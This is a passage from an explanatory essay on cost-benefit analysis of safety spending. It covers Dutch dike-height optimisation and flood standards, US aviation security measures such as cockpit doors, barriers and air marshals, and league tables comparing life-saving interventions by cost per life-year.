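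The fixed cost and the starting height don't appear in the formula. They affect only whether to raise the dike at all, which was an easy decision here. Raising it from 3.25 m to 5.83 m costs about 214 million guilders and reduces the discounted expected loss from 32.4 billion guilders to 13 million.

### What each metre saves

The same figures show how quickly the returns diminish.

| Metre | Height reached | Yearly flood probability | Discounted expected loss prevented | Variable cost |
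|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 m | 1 in 50 | | |
| First | 4.25 m | 1 in 1,000 | 30.8 billion guilders | 40.1 million guilders |
| Second | 5.25 m | 1 in 21,000 | 1.5 billion | 40.1 million |
| Third | 6.25 m | 1 in 440,000 | 72 million | 40.1 million |
| Fourth | 7.25 m | 1 in 9 million | 3.5 million | 40.1 million |

Each metre costs the same as the one before but prevents only about a twentieth as much loss. The third metre as a whole still saves more than it costs. However, its first 58 cm cost 23 million guilders and prevent 62 million of loss, while the remaining 42 cm cost 17 million and prevent only 9 million. The best height therefore lies within the third metre.

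Refusing to build because even a dike of 7.25 m can flood would give up the 30.8 billion guilders saved by the first metre. Looking only at totals could lead to the opposite mistake of building too high. All four metres together cost 270 million guilders, including the fixed cost, and prevent 32.4 billion of loss. Their benefit-cost ratio is about 120, even though the fourth metre wastes more than 36 million.

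These savings depend on rough inputs, but the best height is less sensitive to them. In his 1956 article, van Dantzig doubled his estimate of the material damage to allow for non-material losses, and he called this choice of factor a political decision. Doubling the loss adds only 23 cm to the best height in South Holland, at a cost of about 9 million guilders, because the height depends on the logarithm of the loss. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, gives a starting height of 3.85 m for Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam. Using that height would reduce the discounted expected loss from doing nothing to about 5.3 billion guilders, but the best height would still be 5.83 m.

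### Why the law said 1 in 10,000

The Dutch government required the dikes of South Holland to withstand a water level with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 125,000. By van Dantzig's formula, this means a height of 5.00 m, the design level chosen for Hook of Holland in 1958. Building to 5.00 m instead of 5.83 m saves 33 million guilders in building costs but adds about 148 million in discounted expected loss.

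Eijgenraam explains that the standard was lower partly because the Delta Committee expected some water to run over the top at the design level without breaking the dike. The committee guessed that floods would be 12.5 times less likely than water above the design level. If so, a 1 in 10,000 chance of such high water each year meant a 1 in 125,000 chance of a flood, about the level of safety van Dantzig had calculated. Van Dantzig still wrote in 1960 that the standard was far too low.

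Outside South Holland, officials paid even less attention to building costs. According to Kind, the committee set standards for other parts of the coast by comparing their potential losses with South Holland's, ignoring what the work would cost. For the dikes along the Rhine and Meuse, a separate committee in 1993 considered only standards of 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because earlier dike works had damaged the river landscape. A standard based only on potential losses leaves out I, the cost per metre, which affects the best probability as strongly as D does.

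### Growing wealth and the right moment to build

Sea levels rise, land sinks and the wealth behind a dike grows, so dikes have to be raised more than once. Van Dantzig planned to restore the same flood probability in every later round. Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's economic research bureau, showed that this cannot be the best plan in a growing economy, because it makes up for the higher water but not for the additional wealth that a flood would destroy.

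Van Dantzig tried to cover all future growth in the first round by subtracting the growth rate from the interest rate to get a lower discount rate, r′. This made his plan inconsistent, because anyone who reapplied his formula at the start of the second round would find that the dike needed more height than he had planned. The method also fails as growth approaches the interest rate, because r′ approaches zero and the discounted loss grows without limit. Dutch growth over the following 50 years was about 3.8 per cent a year, close to the 4 per cent interest rate he had assumed.

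Eijgenraam's solution keeps the expected loss, rather than the flood probability, within roughly fixed limits. The expected loss rises each year until it reaches the upper limit, and then the government raises the dike enough to bring the expected loss down to the lower limit. If the loss from a flood doubles between one dike raising and the next, the flood probability has to halve. When fixed costs are high, the limits are far apart, because it is cheaper to build a lot at once and wait longer before building again.

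The upper limit depends on a test stricter than requiring a positive net benefit. In its first year, the new height must reduce the expected loss by at least a year's interest on the cost of the work. Suppose a project costs €100 million, interest is 4 per cent, and the project would prevent €3 million of expected loss this year and 2 per cent more each following year. Its benefits are worth €150 million today, so its net benefit is €50 million. But waiting a year saves €4 million in interest and adds only €3 million of expected loss. If the government waits about 14 years, until the yearly benefit reaches €4 million, the net benefit is worth about €56 million today.

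Eijgenraam recalculated van Dantzig's most pessimistic case for Central Holland, which contains large parts of the four biggest Dutch cities. The correction reduced the first round of dike heightening only slightly, from 244 cm to 236 cm. Later rounds, about 73 years apart, rose from 75 cm to 129 cm because they now had to make up for growing wealth as well as higher water. Using actual economic growth and sea-level rise gave a similar result, since the economy had grown faster than van Dantzig expected and the sea had risen more slowly. Eijgenraam concluded that the legal standard of 1 in 10,000 seemed too low, but he had to use loss estimates from the 1950s because he could find no reliable recent ones.

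### Stricter standards everywhere, or in three regions

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, partly because population and wealth had grown so much. Kind notes that the committee had not compared costs and benefits. Growth is a good reason to tighten standards, as Eijgenraam's correction shows, but a tenfold change is right only where the loss from a flood has risen about tenfold relative to the cost of preventing it, or where the old standard was already too lax.

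The government then asked for that comparison. *Economically efficient standards to protect the Netherlands against flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) reports that the committee's proposal would have required €11.5 billion of dike improvements. It finds that stricter standards were worth their cost in only three regions, and estimates that limiting them to those regions saved about €7.8 billion. *A mixed integer non-linear optimization approach to optimize dike heights* (Brekelmans, Roos and colleagues, 2014) lists the regions as some areas along the Rhine and Meuse, southern Flevoland (including the fast-growing city of Almere), and some areas near Rotterdam.

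Two-thirds of the benefits of the proposed improvements fell in these three regions. If the other €3.7 billion would have paid for the work there, each euro spent on it would have brought about four times as much benefit as a euro spent elsewhere. The recommendation stayed the same when the researchers repeated the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs.

The calculations of Brekelmans and colleagues also show how growth tightens the standard over time. In their plan, Central Holland did not need higher dikes until year 36, when its flood probability would have reached about 1 in 6,700. The next two rounds of heightening came at about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 77,000. These results are more favourable for the area than Eijgenraam's earlier ones, and they deserve more weight because they use newer data.

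In 2012 the responsible minister accepted the study as a basis for new law. The chairman of the second Delta Committee agreed with the study's conclusions, although they contradicted his own committee's advice.

The choice of interest rate remains open to dispute. In Eijgenraam's 2006 model, the best flood probability is almost proportional to the interest rate, so if it is 1 in 3,500 per year at a 4 per cent rate, it is about 1 in 2,000 at 7 per cent. The best dike height changes much less, by about 18 cm with South Holland's value of B.

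### The weakest segment

The Dutch protect low-lying land with dike rings, which are closed loops of dikes, dunes and high ground. A breach anywhere lets the water in, so Brekelmans and colleagues set a ring's flood probability equal to that of its weakest segment. In their model, raising only the other segments does not lower the ring's flood probability.

Suppose a dike ring consists of three identical segments along the same river. Each segment has a yearly flood probability of 1 in 200, and a flood would cost €2 billion. Raising a segment costs €2 million a year and lowers its flood probability to 1 in 2,000.

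| Segments raised | Yearly cost | Flood probability of the ring | Expected loss per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 1 in 200 | €10 million | €0 |
| One | €2 million | 1 in 200 | €10 million | −€2 million |
| Two | €4 million | 1 in 200 | €10 million | −€4 million |
| All three | €6 million | 1 in 2,000 | €1 million | €3 million |

Partial protection is worthless here. The case against the all-or-nothing argument holds for measures that work independently, but these segments do not. An analyst who screened them one at a time would reject all three and miss a gain of €3 million a year. Treating the three segments as one measure and comparing their combined cost with their combined benefit avoids this error. The package would still fail this test if each segment cost more than €3 million a year.

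This doesn't make the argument valid in general. The set of segments has to be complete only within one ring, and a low dike in Friesland does not make a high dike around Rotterdam useless. Even within a ring, the package need not include every segment. Brekelmans and colleagues describe a six-segment ring where the best plan raises only four segments in year 20, because the other two are still much safer. When one segment is far weaker than the others, raising it alone gives the full benefit until it is as strong as the next weakest.

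Segments on different waters may also fail for unrelated reasons, for example in a ring between the Meuse and the Waal, a branch of the Rhine (Eijgenraam 2007, *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*). When the causes are independent, the segments' flood probabilities approximately add up. If the three segments in the example were independent, raising any one of them would prevent almost €9 million of expected loss a year for €2 million, regardless of the other two. Planners therefore need to know whether the same high water threatens all the segments before deciding which ones belong in a package.

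### Dikes that fail before the water reaches the top

Van Dantzig counted only floods in which water comes over the top. A dike can also fail when it becomes saturated and slides, or when water seeping underneath washes out the soil. Dutch law was based on the assumption that good construction would make such failures about ten times less likely than overtopping. The assumption was convenient because engineers can calculate the probability of a water level much more easily than the strength of the ground.

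A national risk study described by TU Delft found that river dikes designed for a water level with an annual probability of 1 in 1,250 often had a flood probability of around 1 in 100, mainly because of weaknesses in the soil. Floods along these rivers were therefore about 12.5 times more likely than the design level suggested, whereas the first Delta Committee had guessed they would be 12.5 times less likely. Eijgenraam points to the same problem in New Orleans, where flood defences collapsed under water pressure long before the water could flow over them. He adds that builders make Dutch dikes higher than the design water level to allow for strong winds, but this safety margin does little for a dike that fails from below.

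A calculation that leaves out one way a dike can fail may be wrong with no visible sign of the error. Suppose the South Holland dike had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of failing because its soil gave way, regardless of the water level or the dike's height. This would add 1.6 billion guilders to the discounted expected loss, more than a hundred times the 13 million that remains from overtopping at 5.83 m. Van Dantzig's formula would still give 5.83 m, because raising the dike wouldn't make soil failure less likely. That height would be right, but the government would have missed a much larger danger and the measures against it, such as widening the dike.

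If high water can cause the soil to fail, the height chosen for the dike can also be wrong. A dike that gives way whenever the water reaches 4.5 m provides no more protection at a height of 5.83 m than at 5 m. Weak soil then limits protection as a low segment would, so planners have to evaluate strengthening the soil and raising the dike together.

### New standards and rising costs

Since 2017 Dutch law has limited the probability of a flood instead of requiring dikes to withstand a particular water level, so engineers must count soil failures as well as overtopping. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2025), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament, explains how the government set the limits. By 2050, nobody living behind a major dike should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The limit on flood probability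 is stricter where a flood could kill many people or cause great economic damage. Each of 237 stretches of flood defence has its own limit, which allows for expected growth in population and wealth up to 2050.

Minimising total cost does not produce the limit on each person's risk. Van Dantzig's formula implies that a small community behind a long, expensive dike should accept more frequent floods than a city. Eijgenraam defended this as fair in one sense, because giving every resident the same sum to spend on dikes would rank the areas in roughly the same order. He also accepted that people may want a minimum level of safety for everyone, which he said politicians would have to choose.

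The programme to meet these standards is short of money. According to the minister's 2025 letter, about 1,400 km of dikes remained to be strengthened by 2050, at a cost of €14 billion to €23 billion, and about €12 billion was available. The expected shortfall for 2030 to 2036 alone was €2.5 billion. An earlier estimate of the length, in a budget document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, was 2,000 km. The estimate fell largely because a stretch that fails its standard may need work only on its weak parts.

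A year later, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026) reported that 230 of the 1,400 km met the standard after ten years of work, and that costs were rising faster than inflation. To finish by 2050, the programme would have to strengthen about 49 km a year, roughly twice its pace so far. The government has since agreed on extra funding for 2030 to 2036 and will decide in 2030 whether the programme needs more, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*. The Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026) still says everyone behind the dikes should have the basic level of protection by 2050.

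Dikes also compete for money with other water projects. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, reports that the country spends just over €11 billion a year, about 1 per cent of its gross domestic product, on flood defences, fresh water and adapting to climate change. Co Verdaas, who oversees the national delta programme, wants it to spend at least 2 per cent, and says even that would not prevent all climate damage. But nobody can tell from a share of national income which projects are worth their cost.

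The ministry is also looking for places where it can safely build less. In its 2026 letter, it argues that unnecessarily strict standards take money from dikes that urgently need work. It plans to relax the standards for several stretches, mostly on the Wadden Islands off the north coast, where earlier calculations had underestimated how many people could reach safety in time. On the island of Schiermonnikoog, the permitted flood probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 100, which would remove most of the planned dike work. Each resident's annual risk of dying in a flood would stay within the limit of 1 in 100,000 as long as the chance of dying when a flood occurred was no more than 1 in 1,000. Local officials asked for a separate standard for the islands, but the minister refused because he wanted one method for the whole country.

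## Cockpit doors and air marshals

Dutch engineers could use records of earlier high water to estimate how often the water would reach a given height. Analysts of terrorism have much less data. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers seized four American airliners and flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. Nearly 3,000 people died. No terrorist attack before or since has come close to that scale, but the US government had to decide how much to spend on preventing a repeat.

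Two of its measures target this event at very different costs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, required airlines to install hardened cockpit doors by April 2003 and keep them locked. The government also expanded the Federal Air Marshal Service, whose armed officers fly among passengers, from 33 marshals to several thousand.

### Cost per life saved

In 2008 an engineer and a political scientist, Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the two by their *cost per life saved*. This is a measure's yearly cost divided by the number of deaths it can be expected to prevent in a year:

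cost per life saved = yearly cost ÷ (risk reduction × yearly deaths without the measure).

| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Yearly deaths without the new security | 300 | 300 |
| Risk reduction | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Deaths prevented per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

At the time, US regulators typically accepted costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, a standard that the doors met easily and the air marshals missed by a wide margin. The marshals would also fail at the $14.2 million that the US government now uses as the value of a statistical life.

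Stewart and Mueller add that the marshals' budget could save far more lives elsewhere. They calculate that spending $5 million a year on smoke alarms would save 25 to 30 people, but they mistakenly treat $200,000 as the cost of saving a life. Tengs and Graham, in the 1996 chapter they rely on, give that as the cost of saving one *year* of life. If each death prevented saves 40 years, smoke alarms cost about $8 million per life, which is still less than a twentieth of the figure for marshals.

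### Where the inputs come from

The costs are the most certain figures. Each door cost $30,000 to $50,000, and the FAA estimated the total for more than 6,000 aircraft at $300 million to $500 million over ten years, including the extra fuel to carry heavier doors. The air marshals' budget was $719 million in 2007, and airlines said they lost another $195 million a year by giving marshals free seats, usually in first class.

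Stewart and Mueller get 300 deaths a year by assuming that, without new security, terrorists would repeat the attacks of 2001 once every ten years. They chose ten years because they date the heightened threat from al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks, to 1992–2001. They think the assumption favors security spending, since hijackers had killed nobody in the United States in the years before 2001.

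The risk reductions are mostly judgement. Stewart and Mueller assume that everything done before boarding, from intelligence work to airport screening, stops half of all attempted repeats. They divide the other half equally among hardened doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and marshals on board, which gives each 16.67 per cent. But marshals are on fewer than 5 per cent of flights, by press estimates. Stewart and Mueller use 10 per cent, in case the service can pick out the riskier flights, which reduces the marshals' share to 1.67 per cent.

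No data support the equal split. In 2009 the policy analyst Robert Poole said the assumption that in-flight measures matter a great deal was consistent with informal thinking among aviation security specialists, which gives it some credibility but doesn't test it. The shares also add up to 100 per cent when marshals are on every flight, which implies that the full set of measures would stop every hijacking. Stewart and Mueller accept that this is too optimistic. Schneier, for example, had imagined a flight with fewer passengers than hijackers.

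They therefore recalculated the results under other assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Doors, cost per life saved | Marshals, cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $180 million |
| Measures before boarding stop 80% of attempts | $2 million | $450 million |
| Passengers and crew do not resist | $533,000 | $120 million |
| Measures before boarding stop nothing | $400,000 | $90 million |

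The doors stay below the $10 million limit if they reduce the risk by at least 1.33 per cent, while the marshals would have to reduce it by at least 30 per cent. Even if no other security measure worked and a marshal on board always stopped a hijacking, marshals would have to be on 30 per cent of flights.

Doors rank above marshals however common hijackings are. Marshals cost 22.5 times as much and prevent a tenth as many deaths, so saving a life with marshals costs 225 times as much as saving one with doors. The number of attacks affects only whether each measure is worth buying. Given the study's other figures, doors meet the $10 million limit if an attack like that of 2001 would otherwise happen at least once every 125 years, while marshals meet it only if almost two such attacks would otherwise happen every year.

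### Deciding without a probability

That last calculation is a form of break-even analysis, which reverses the usual order of work. Instead of estimating the probability of an attack and then calculating the net benefit, the analyst calculates the break-even probability and asks whether the real one is likely to be higher. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used this approach for three measures. They set

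attack probability × loss × risk reduction = yearly cost

and solved for the attack probability. The attack here is an attempt that would succeed if no security stood in its way.

One of the three measures, the secondary barrier, was new. It is a light gate between the cabin and the cockpit door, and the crew closes it before a pilot comes out. Pilots have to open the door during long flights for meals and to use the lavatory, and a hardened door gives no protection while open. The other two measures were air marshals and a programme that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns.

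The study puts the loss from a successful attack at $50 billion, within a range from about $10 billion, for an attack like the one on the Pentagon, to $100 billion. The upper figure is half the highest estimate of total losses from the 2001 attacks, because two aircraft caused most of that damage.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Additional share of attempts stopped | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
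| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 1 in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 1 in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 per year |

For the marshals, Stewart and Mueller rounded a best estimate of 0.6 per cent up to 1 per cent. Without this rounding, the break-even rate would be about 3.6 attacks a year.

The method shows where a disagreement about the threat would change the decision. Someone who expects one attempt in 10 years and someone who expects one in 100 years should both buy the barriers and reject the marshals, without first settling which of them is right. They would disagree about the armed pilots, and better intelligence about the threat would be worth paying for only for that decision.

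Break-even analysis still requires an estimate of how well a measure works. The barrier's break-even rate ranges from about one attack in 1,000 years to one in 22 years, depending on its effectiveness and the size of the loss. Even with the assumed risk reduction doubled and the loss quadrupled to $200 billion, the marshals would break even only if there were more than one attack every two years.

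### Overlapping layers

Unlike the measures in the three-hazard example, security measures affect one another's net benefit. An air marshal, for example, adds no protection against a hijacker whom airport screeners have already caught.

The 2013 study estimates the share of hijacking attempts that succeed by multiplying the shares that get past each layer of security. It assumes that each of eleven measures before boarding stops 10 per cent of the attempts that reach it, so 31 per cent (0.9^11) get through. Passengers then stop 5 per cent of the attempts that reach them, crew 10 per cent, other police officers on board 1 per cent and the hardened door 75 per cent, so about 6.6 per cent of all attempts succeed. A marshal service that stops a tenth of these therefore prevents only 0.66 per cent of all attempts from succeeding.

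The same inputs show how much the marshals' value depends on the other layers:

| Other in-flight protection, besides passengers, crew and police | Attempts that succeed without marshals | Attempts that marshals stop | Break-even attack rate for marshals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 2.7% | 0.9 per year |
| Hardened doors | 6.6% | 0.66% | 3.6 per year |
| Doors and secondary barriers | 1.7% | 0.17% | 14 per year |
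| Doors, barriers and armed pilots on half of flights | 0.8% | 0.08% | 29 per year |

The marshals are equally effective in every row, but each added layer leaves fewer attempts for them to stop. Stewart and Mueller proposed installing barriers on all aircraft, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the marshals' budget by three-quarters. Making the first two changes but keeping the full marshal service would cost $900 million a year more than their proposal and stop about one more attempt in 1,600.

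An analyst who judges the segments of a dike ring one at a time may build too little. With overlapping layers of protection, the same method can lead to too much spending, because each layer reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose attacks cause an expected loss of $100 million a year, and each of two measures costs $20 million and stops 90 per cent of the attacks that reach it.

| Measures in place | Yearly cost | Remaining expected loss | Total |
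|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Either one | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Both | $40 million | $1 million | $41 million |

An analyst who assesses each measure as if it were the only one will buy both and waste $11 million a year. When both are in place, each costs $20 million a year and prevents only $9 million of additional loss. Dropping both for that reason would be far worse, because the expected loss would rise to $100 million. The analyst has to compare whole combinations, or drop one measure and then reassess the other.

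The same caution applies to *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018), which models 18 layers of protection against bombs rather than hijackings. The layers include the chance that the bomb is defective and the chance that the aircraft survives the explosion, and together they stop about 93 per cent of attempts by a terrorist organisation. Removing air marshals alone would lower that figure by 0.07 percentage points, and the part of their cost assigned to stopping bombs returns about two cents per dollar. Airport checkpoints return only 15 cents per dollar, but this doesn't mean that a government could safely abolish them along with several other layers.

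Extra layers also bring diminishing returns. Israel interviews every passenger and puts marshals on every flight of its national airline, El Al. Copying this in the United States would raise yearly spending on aviation security from about $10 billion to $100 billion. In the 2018 model, it would stop 97 or 98 per cent of bomb plots instead of 93 per cent. At the study's assumed attack rate of 15 per cent a year and loss of $25 billion, stopping another five per cent of all plots would be worth about $190 million a year.

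These calculations assume that the layers work independently, but some may interfere with one another. Passengers may hesitate to tackle a hijacker if they think a marshal will do it. A hardened door protects whoever is behind it, including a hijacker who gets in while it is open. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. A full account of the doors would subtract such deaths from the 50 a year that Stewart and Mueller expect them to prevent, though one such crash in two decades would not change the conclusion about the doors.

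Passengers may also be less useful than the 2008 study assumed. The 2013 paper cites a committee of RTCA, an aviation standards organisation, which found that a trained team could rush an open cockpit within seconds. The committee excluded passengers from its analysis because they could not be relied on to react in time. By 2013 Stewart and Mueller gave passengers only a 5 per cent chance of stopping a hijacking, though they thought this too low. They had abandoned the equal split, but doors and barriers still did much better than marshals.

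### Attackers who give up or go elsewhere

The 2008 study reports that air marshals had made 59 arrests since 2001, none of them related to terrorism. A supporter could argue that the marshals deterred terrorists from attempting hijackings. The arrest record cannot settle this, because it would be the same whether marshals deterred every hijacker or none.

Air marshals cover few flights, which limits how much they can plausibly deter attackers. If marshals flew on a random 5 per cent of flights, plotters who planned to seize four aircraft would have a 19 per cent chance of meeting at least one marshal. At 10 per cent coverage, the chance would be 34 per cent. That might discourage a cautious group, but it would also have to get past the locked cockpit doors on all four aircraft. Doors and airport screening also deter attackers, which leaves fewer for marshals to deter.

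Other critics doubt that standard risk analysis suits terrorism, because terrorists, unlike floods, can study the defences and adapt. The 2013 study cites Louis Anthony Cox and Gerald Brown among them. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are neither very intelligent nor very adaptable, and that their choice of targets often looks random to anyone trying to predict it. That reply is weak here, because the hijackers of 2001 exploited the standard advice to crews, which was to cooperate and get the aircraft on the ground.

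The 2018 study also models some ways terrorists might adapt. If they tricked an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb, intelligence services and no-fly lists would be useless, and the share of attempts stopped would fall from 93 to 89 per cent. But the bomb would then need a timer or a pressure trigger, which would make it more likely to fail and bring the figure back up to 91 per cent. Stewart and Mueller think the most sensible adaptation would be to attack something other than airliners.

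The all-or-nothing argument could still apply if attackers switch targets, because protecting one target achieves nothing if every attacker moves to another and does the same harm there. Stopping an attack that would cause a loss L is worth L − sM, where s is the chance that the attackers switch and M is the loss they then cause. The benefit is zero only if s is 1 and M is as large as L.

Terrorists could cause losses on the scale of 2001 at few other targets. If every hijacker stopped by a secondary barrier went on to cause a $10 billion loss elsewhere, stopping a $50 billion attack would still be worth $40 billion. The barrier's break-even probability would rise only from 0.54 to 0.68 per cent a year. The possibility that attackers will switch targets is a much stronger objection to guarding one of many similar targets, such as a shopping centre, because they can do about as much harm at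 the next one.

### Other losses and risk aversion

The 2008 study counted only deaths, although the attacks also destroyed buildings and disrupted the economy. Stewart and Mueller replied that including economic losses would roughly double the benefits, but including the economic harm done by taxation would also roughly double the cost of government spending, so the two corrections would cancel out. Their 2013 study undermines this reply because it values the deaths in the 2001 attacks at about $20 billion and total losses at up to $200 billion, which would multiply the benefits by as much as ten rather than two.

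This brings the marshals much closer to passing a cost-benefit test. If an attack costing $200 billion would otherwise happen every ten years, the expected loss is $20 billion a year, and a 1.67 per cent reduction is worth $333 million. The benefit-cost ratio for the $900 million service is then 0.37. In the 2018 study, Stewart and Mueller accept ratios as low as 0.33 for security measures, so the marshals would narrowly pass. They follow British safety regulators, who require a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

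But this result depends on the highest estimate of the loss, a high attack rate and an equal split that ignores overlap. If the marshals stop 0.66 per cent of attempts and cost $1.2 billion, as in the 2013 study, the ratio falls to 0.11. The case against the marshals is therefore strong, though weaker than the figure of $180 million per life suggests.

A government might also keep the marshals because it is risk-averse. Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller (2011), in *Homeland security*, note that governments are normally risk-neutral but that many decision-makers become risk-averse about rare catastrophes. In *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking*, Stewart and Mueller used utility functions to measure how risk-averse a government would need to be to keep the marshals, and simulations to allow for uncertain inputs. According to the 2018 study, a very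 risk-averse decision-maker has a 48 per cent chance of preferring to keep them if the yearly probability of attack is 1 per cent. Few government agencies, if any, show that much risk aversion in their other decisions.

The logarithmic utility function used for the household helps to explain why. Under that function, the household would pay about twice the expected loss to avoid a risk of losing five-sixths of its wealth. For a risk of losing 1 per cent, it would pay only about half a per cent more than the expected loss. The highest estimate of what the 2001 attacks cost the US economy is close to 1 per cent of yearly output. An official may still have personal reasons to be cautious, since the public would blame whoever cut the marshals before an attack.

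### The rule on secondary barriers

In 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to require secondary barriers on new passenger aircraft delivered to US airlines. The agency had a one-year deadline but took almost five years. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) puts the cost at $35,000 per aircraft, plus training. Over about 50 years the rule would cost $236.5 million in present value at a 7 per cent discount rate, or $20.3 million a year.

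The FAA used break-even analysis rather than estimating the benefits directly. It valued a single-aircraft attack at $35.7 billion, half the estimated losses in New York in 2001, and divided the $236.5 million cost by that figure to get a break-even probability of 0.66 per cent a year. Stewart and Mueller had estimated the benefits directly in a 2019 paper, which a member of the FAA's advisory working group on barriers gave to the group. The agency declined to endorse the paper because the inputs were too uncertain. For example, Stewart and Mueller assumed that airport checkpoints stop 15 per cent of attempts, while other researchers had estimated 50 per cent.

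A commenter whom the FAA treats as an author of the 2019 paper objected that the 0.66 per cent figure is not a yearly probability, because it comes from dividing a cost spread over 50 years by the loss from one attack. Dividing the yearly cost of $20.3 million by the same loss gives 0.057 per cent, or about one attack in 1,760 years. The FAA rejected the correction and replied that 0.66 per cent means one attack in 151 years. The commenter was right, because at 0.66 per cent a year the expected benefit would be $236 million a year, more than eleven times the yearly cost.

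Another of the FAA's assumptions works in the opposite direction. The FAA did not estimate how well other layers of security work, so its calculation in effect assumes that they stop no attacks and that the barriers stop them all. If the barriers instead stop an additional 5 per cent of attempts, as in the 2013 study, the break-even rate is about 1.1 per cent a year. The barriers are then worth their cost only if a serious attempt is likely at least once in 88 years, which leaves much less room for error than once in 1,760 years.

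A secondary cockpit barrier must delay an intruder for at least five seconds, which should be long enough to close and lock the cockpit door. The FAA's requirement to install one was due to apply to aircraft built after 25 August 2025. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Grants Delay for Secondary Flight Deck Barrier Rule* reports that airlines asked for two more years because the FAA had not yet certified any manufacturer's barrier, and that the agency gave them one year. In July 2026, the FAA refused a further exemption for two models of Embraer regional jet, according to Jetsetter Guide's *Pilots Urge FAA to Mandate Cockpit Barrier Retrofits*. Kirby's *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits* (2026) reports that the exemption ended on 25 August 2026 and barriers became compulsory on new aircraft.

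Cockpit doors and barriers might also delay people who are not hijackers. *What an airline passenger encounters when they try to storm a cockpit* (Skores, 2026) describes a Frontier Airlines flight in May 2026 on which a passenger tried to open an exit and then to force his way into the cockpit. Stewart and Mueller count only planned repeats of the 2001 attacks, so their figures leave out any benefit from doors and barriers in such cases.

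The pilots' union now wants barriers on aircraft already in service. Congress has ordered the FAA to write a rule requiring them, a process that the Congressional Research Service (2024) expected to take about four and a half years. An advisory committee delivered its recommendations in September 2025, according to Airways' *ALPA Urges FAA to Require Secondary Flight Deck Barriers on Existing Aircraft*, but they don't bind airlines.

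Retrofitting should be assessed separately from fitting new aircraft, because a barrier on an old aircraft will be in service for fewer years. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a $35,000 barrier costs about $2,350 a year on an aircraft that will fly for 20 more years and $7,640 a year on one that will retire in five. The break-even probability is therefore more than three times as high for the older aircraft, even if installation costs no more. This suggests starting with the newest aircraft and leaving out those close to retirement.

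The union's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that protection should not depend on which aircraft is used for a flight. His argument is strongest if hijackers can find out which aircraft lack barriers. They could then choose one of those, and the barriers already installed would prevent few attacks until almost every aircraft had one. The FAA expects that to take until 2047 without retrofits, and the rule does not cover foreign airlines. If hijackers cannot tell which aircraft have barriers, each barrier helps protect its aircraft's flights as soon as it is installed.

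## Life-saving rules in the United States

Saving a life with air marshals costs 225 times as much as saving one with cockpit doors, by Stewart and Mueller's figures. Analysts who compared large numbers of American safety measures in the 1980s and 1990s found much wider gaps. They call a ranking of measures by cost per life saved a league table, after the standings of English football clubs. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its first league table, covering 50 rules, in 1992.

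If the gaps in cost-effectiveness are real, a country could save many more lives for the same money by moving spending from the least cost-effective measures to the most. Critics replied that the tables included rules nobody had adopted and gave little weight to diseases that develop slowly.

### Five hundred measures compared

For *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues at Harvard collected published estimates for 587 American measures that lower the risk of premature death, such as vaccinations, fire prevention and limits on benzene emissions. They compared the measures by net cost per life-year. A life-year is one year added to one person's life, and net cost is the cost of a measure minus any savings it brings, such as medical treatment that patients no longer need. Earlier analysts had used different methods, so the team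 set common definitions and revised the published figures to match where it could.

| Kind of measure | Median cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2.8 million |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median toxin control cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical measure. But these medians count every measure equally, regardless of how much, if anything, the country spends on it.

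### What the same money could have bought

In a 1996 chapter, Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, estimated what the country lost by ignoring these differences. For each of the 185 measures for which they had national figures, they asked experts what share of the people it was meant for received it. Together the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years, or about $36,000 per life-year.

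In a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, Tengs described a hypothetical plan for spending the same $21.4 billion. The researchers ranked the measures by cost per additional life-year and funded them in order, starting with the least expensive, until the money ran out. The last measure funded cost about $600,000 per life-year. The plan would have saved about 1.23 million life-years, more than twice as many as the actual spending did.

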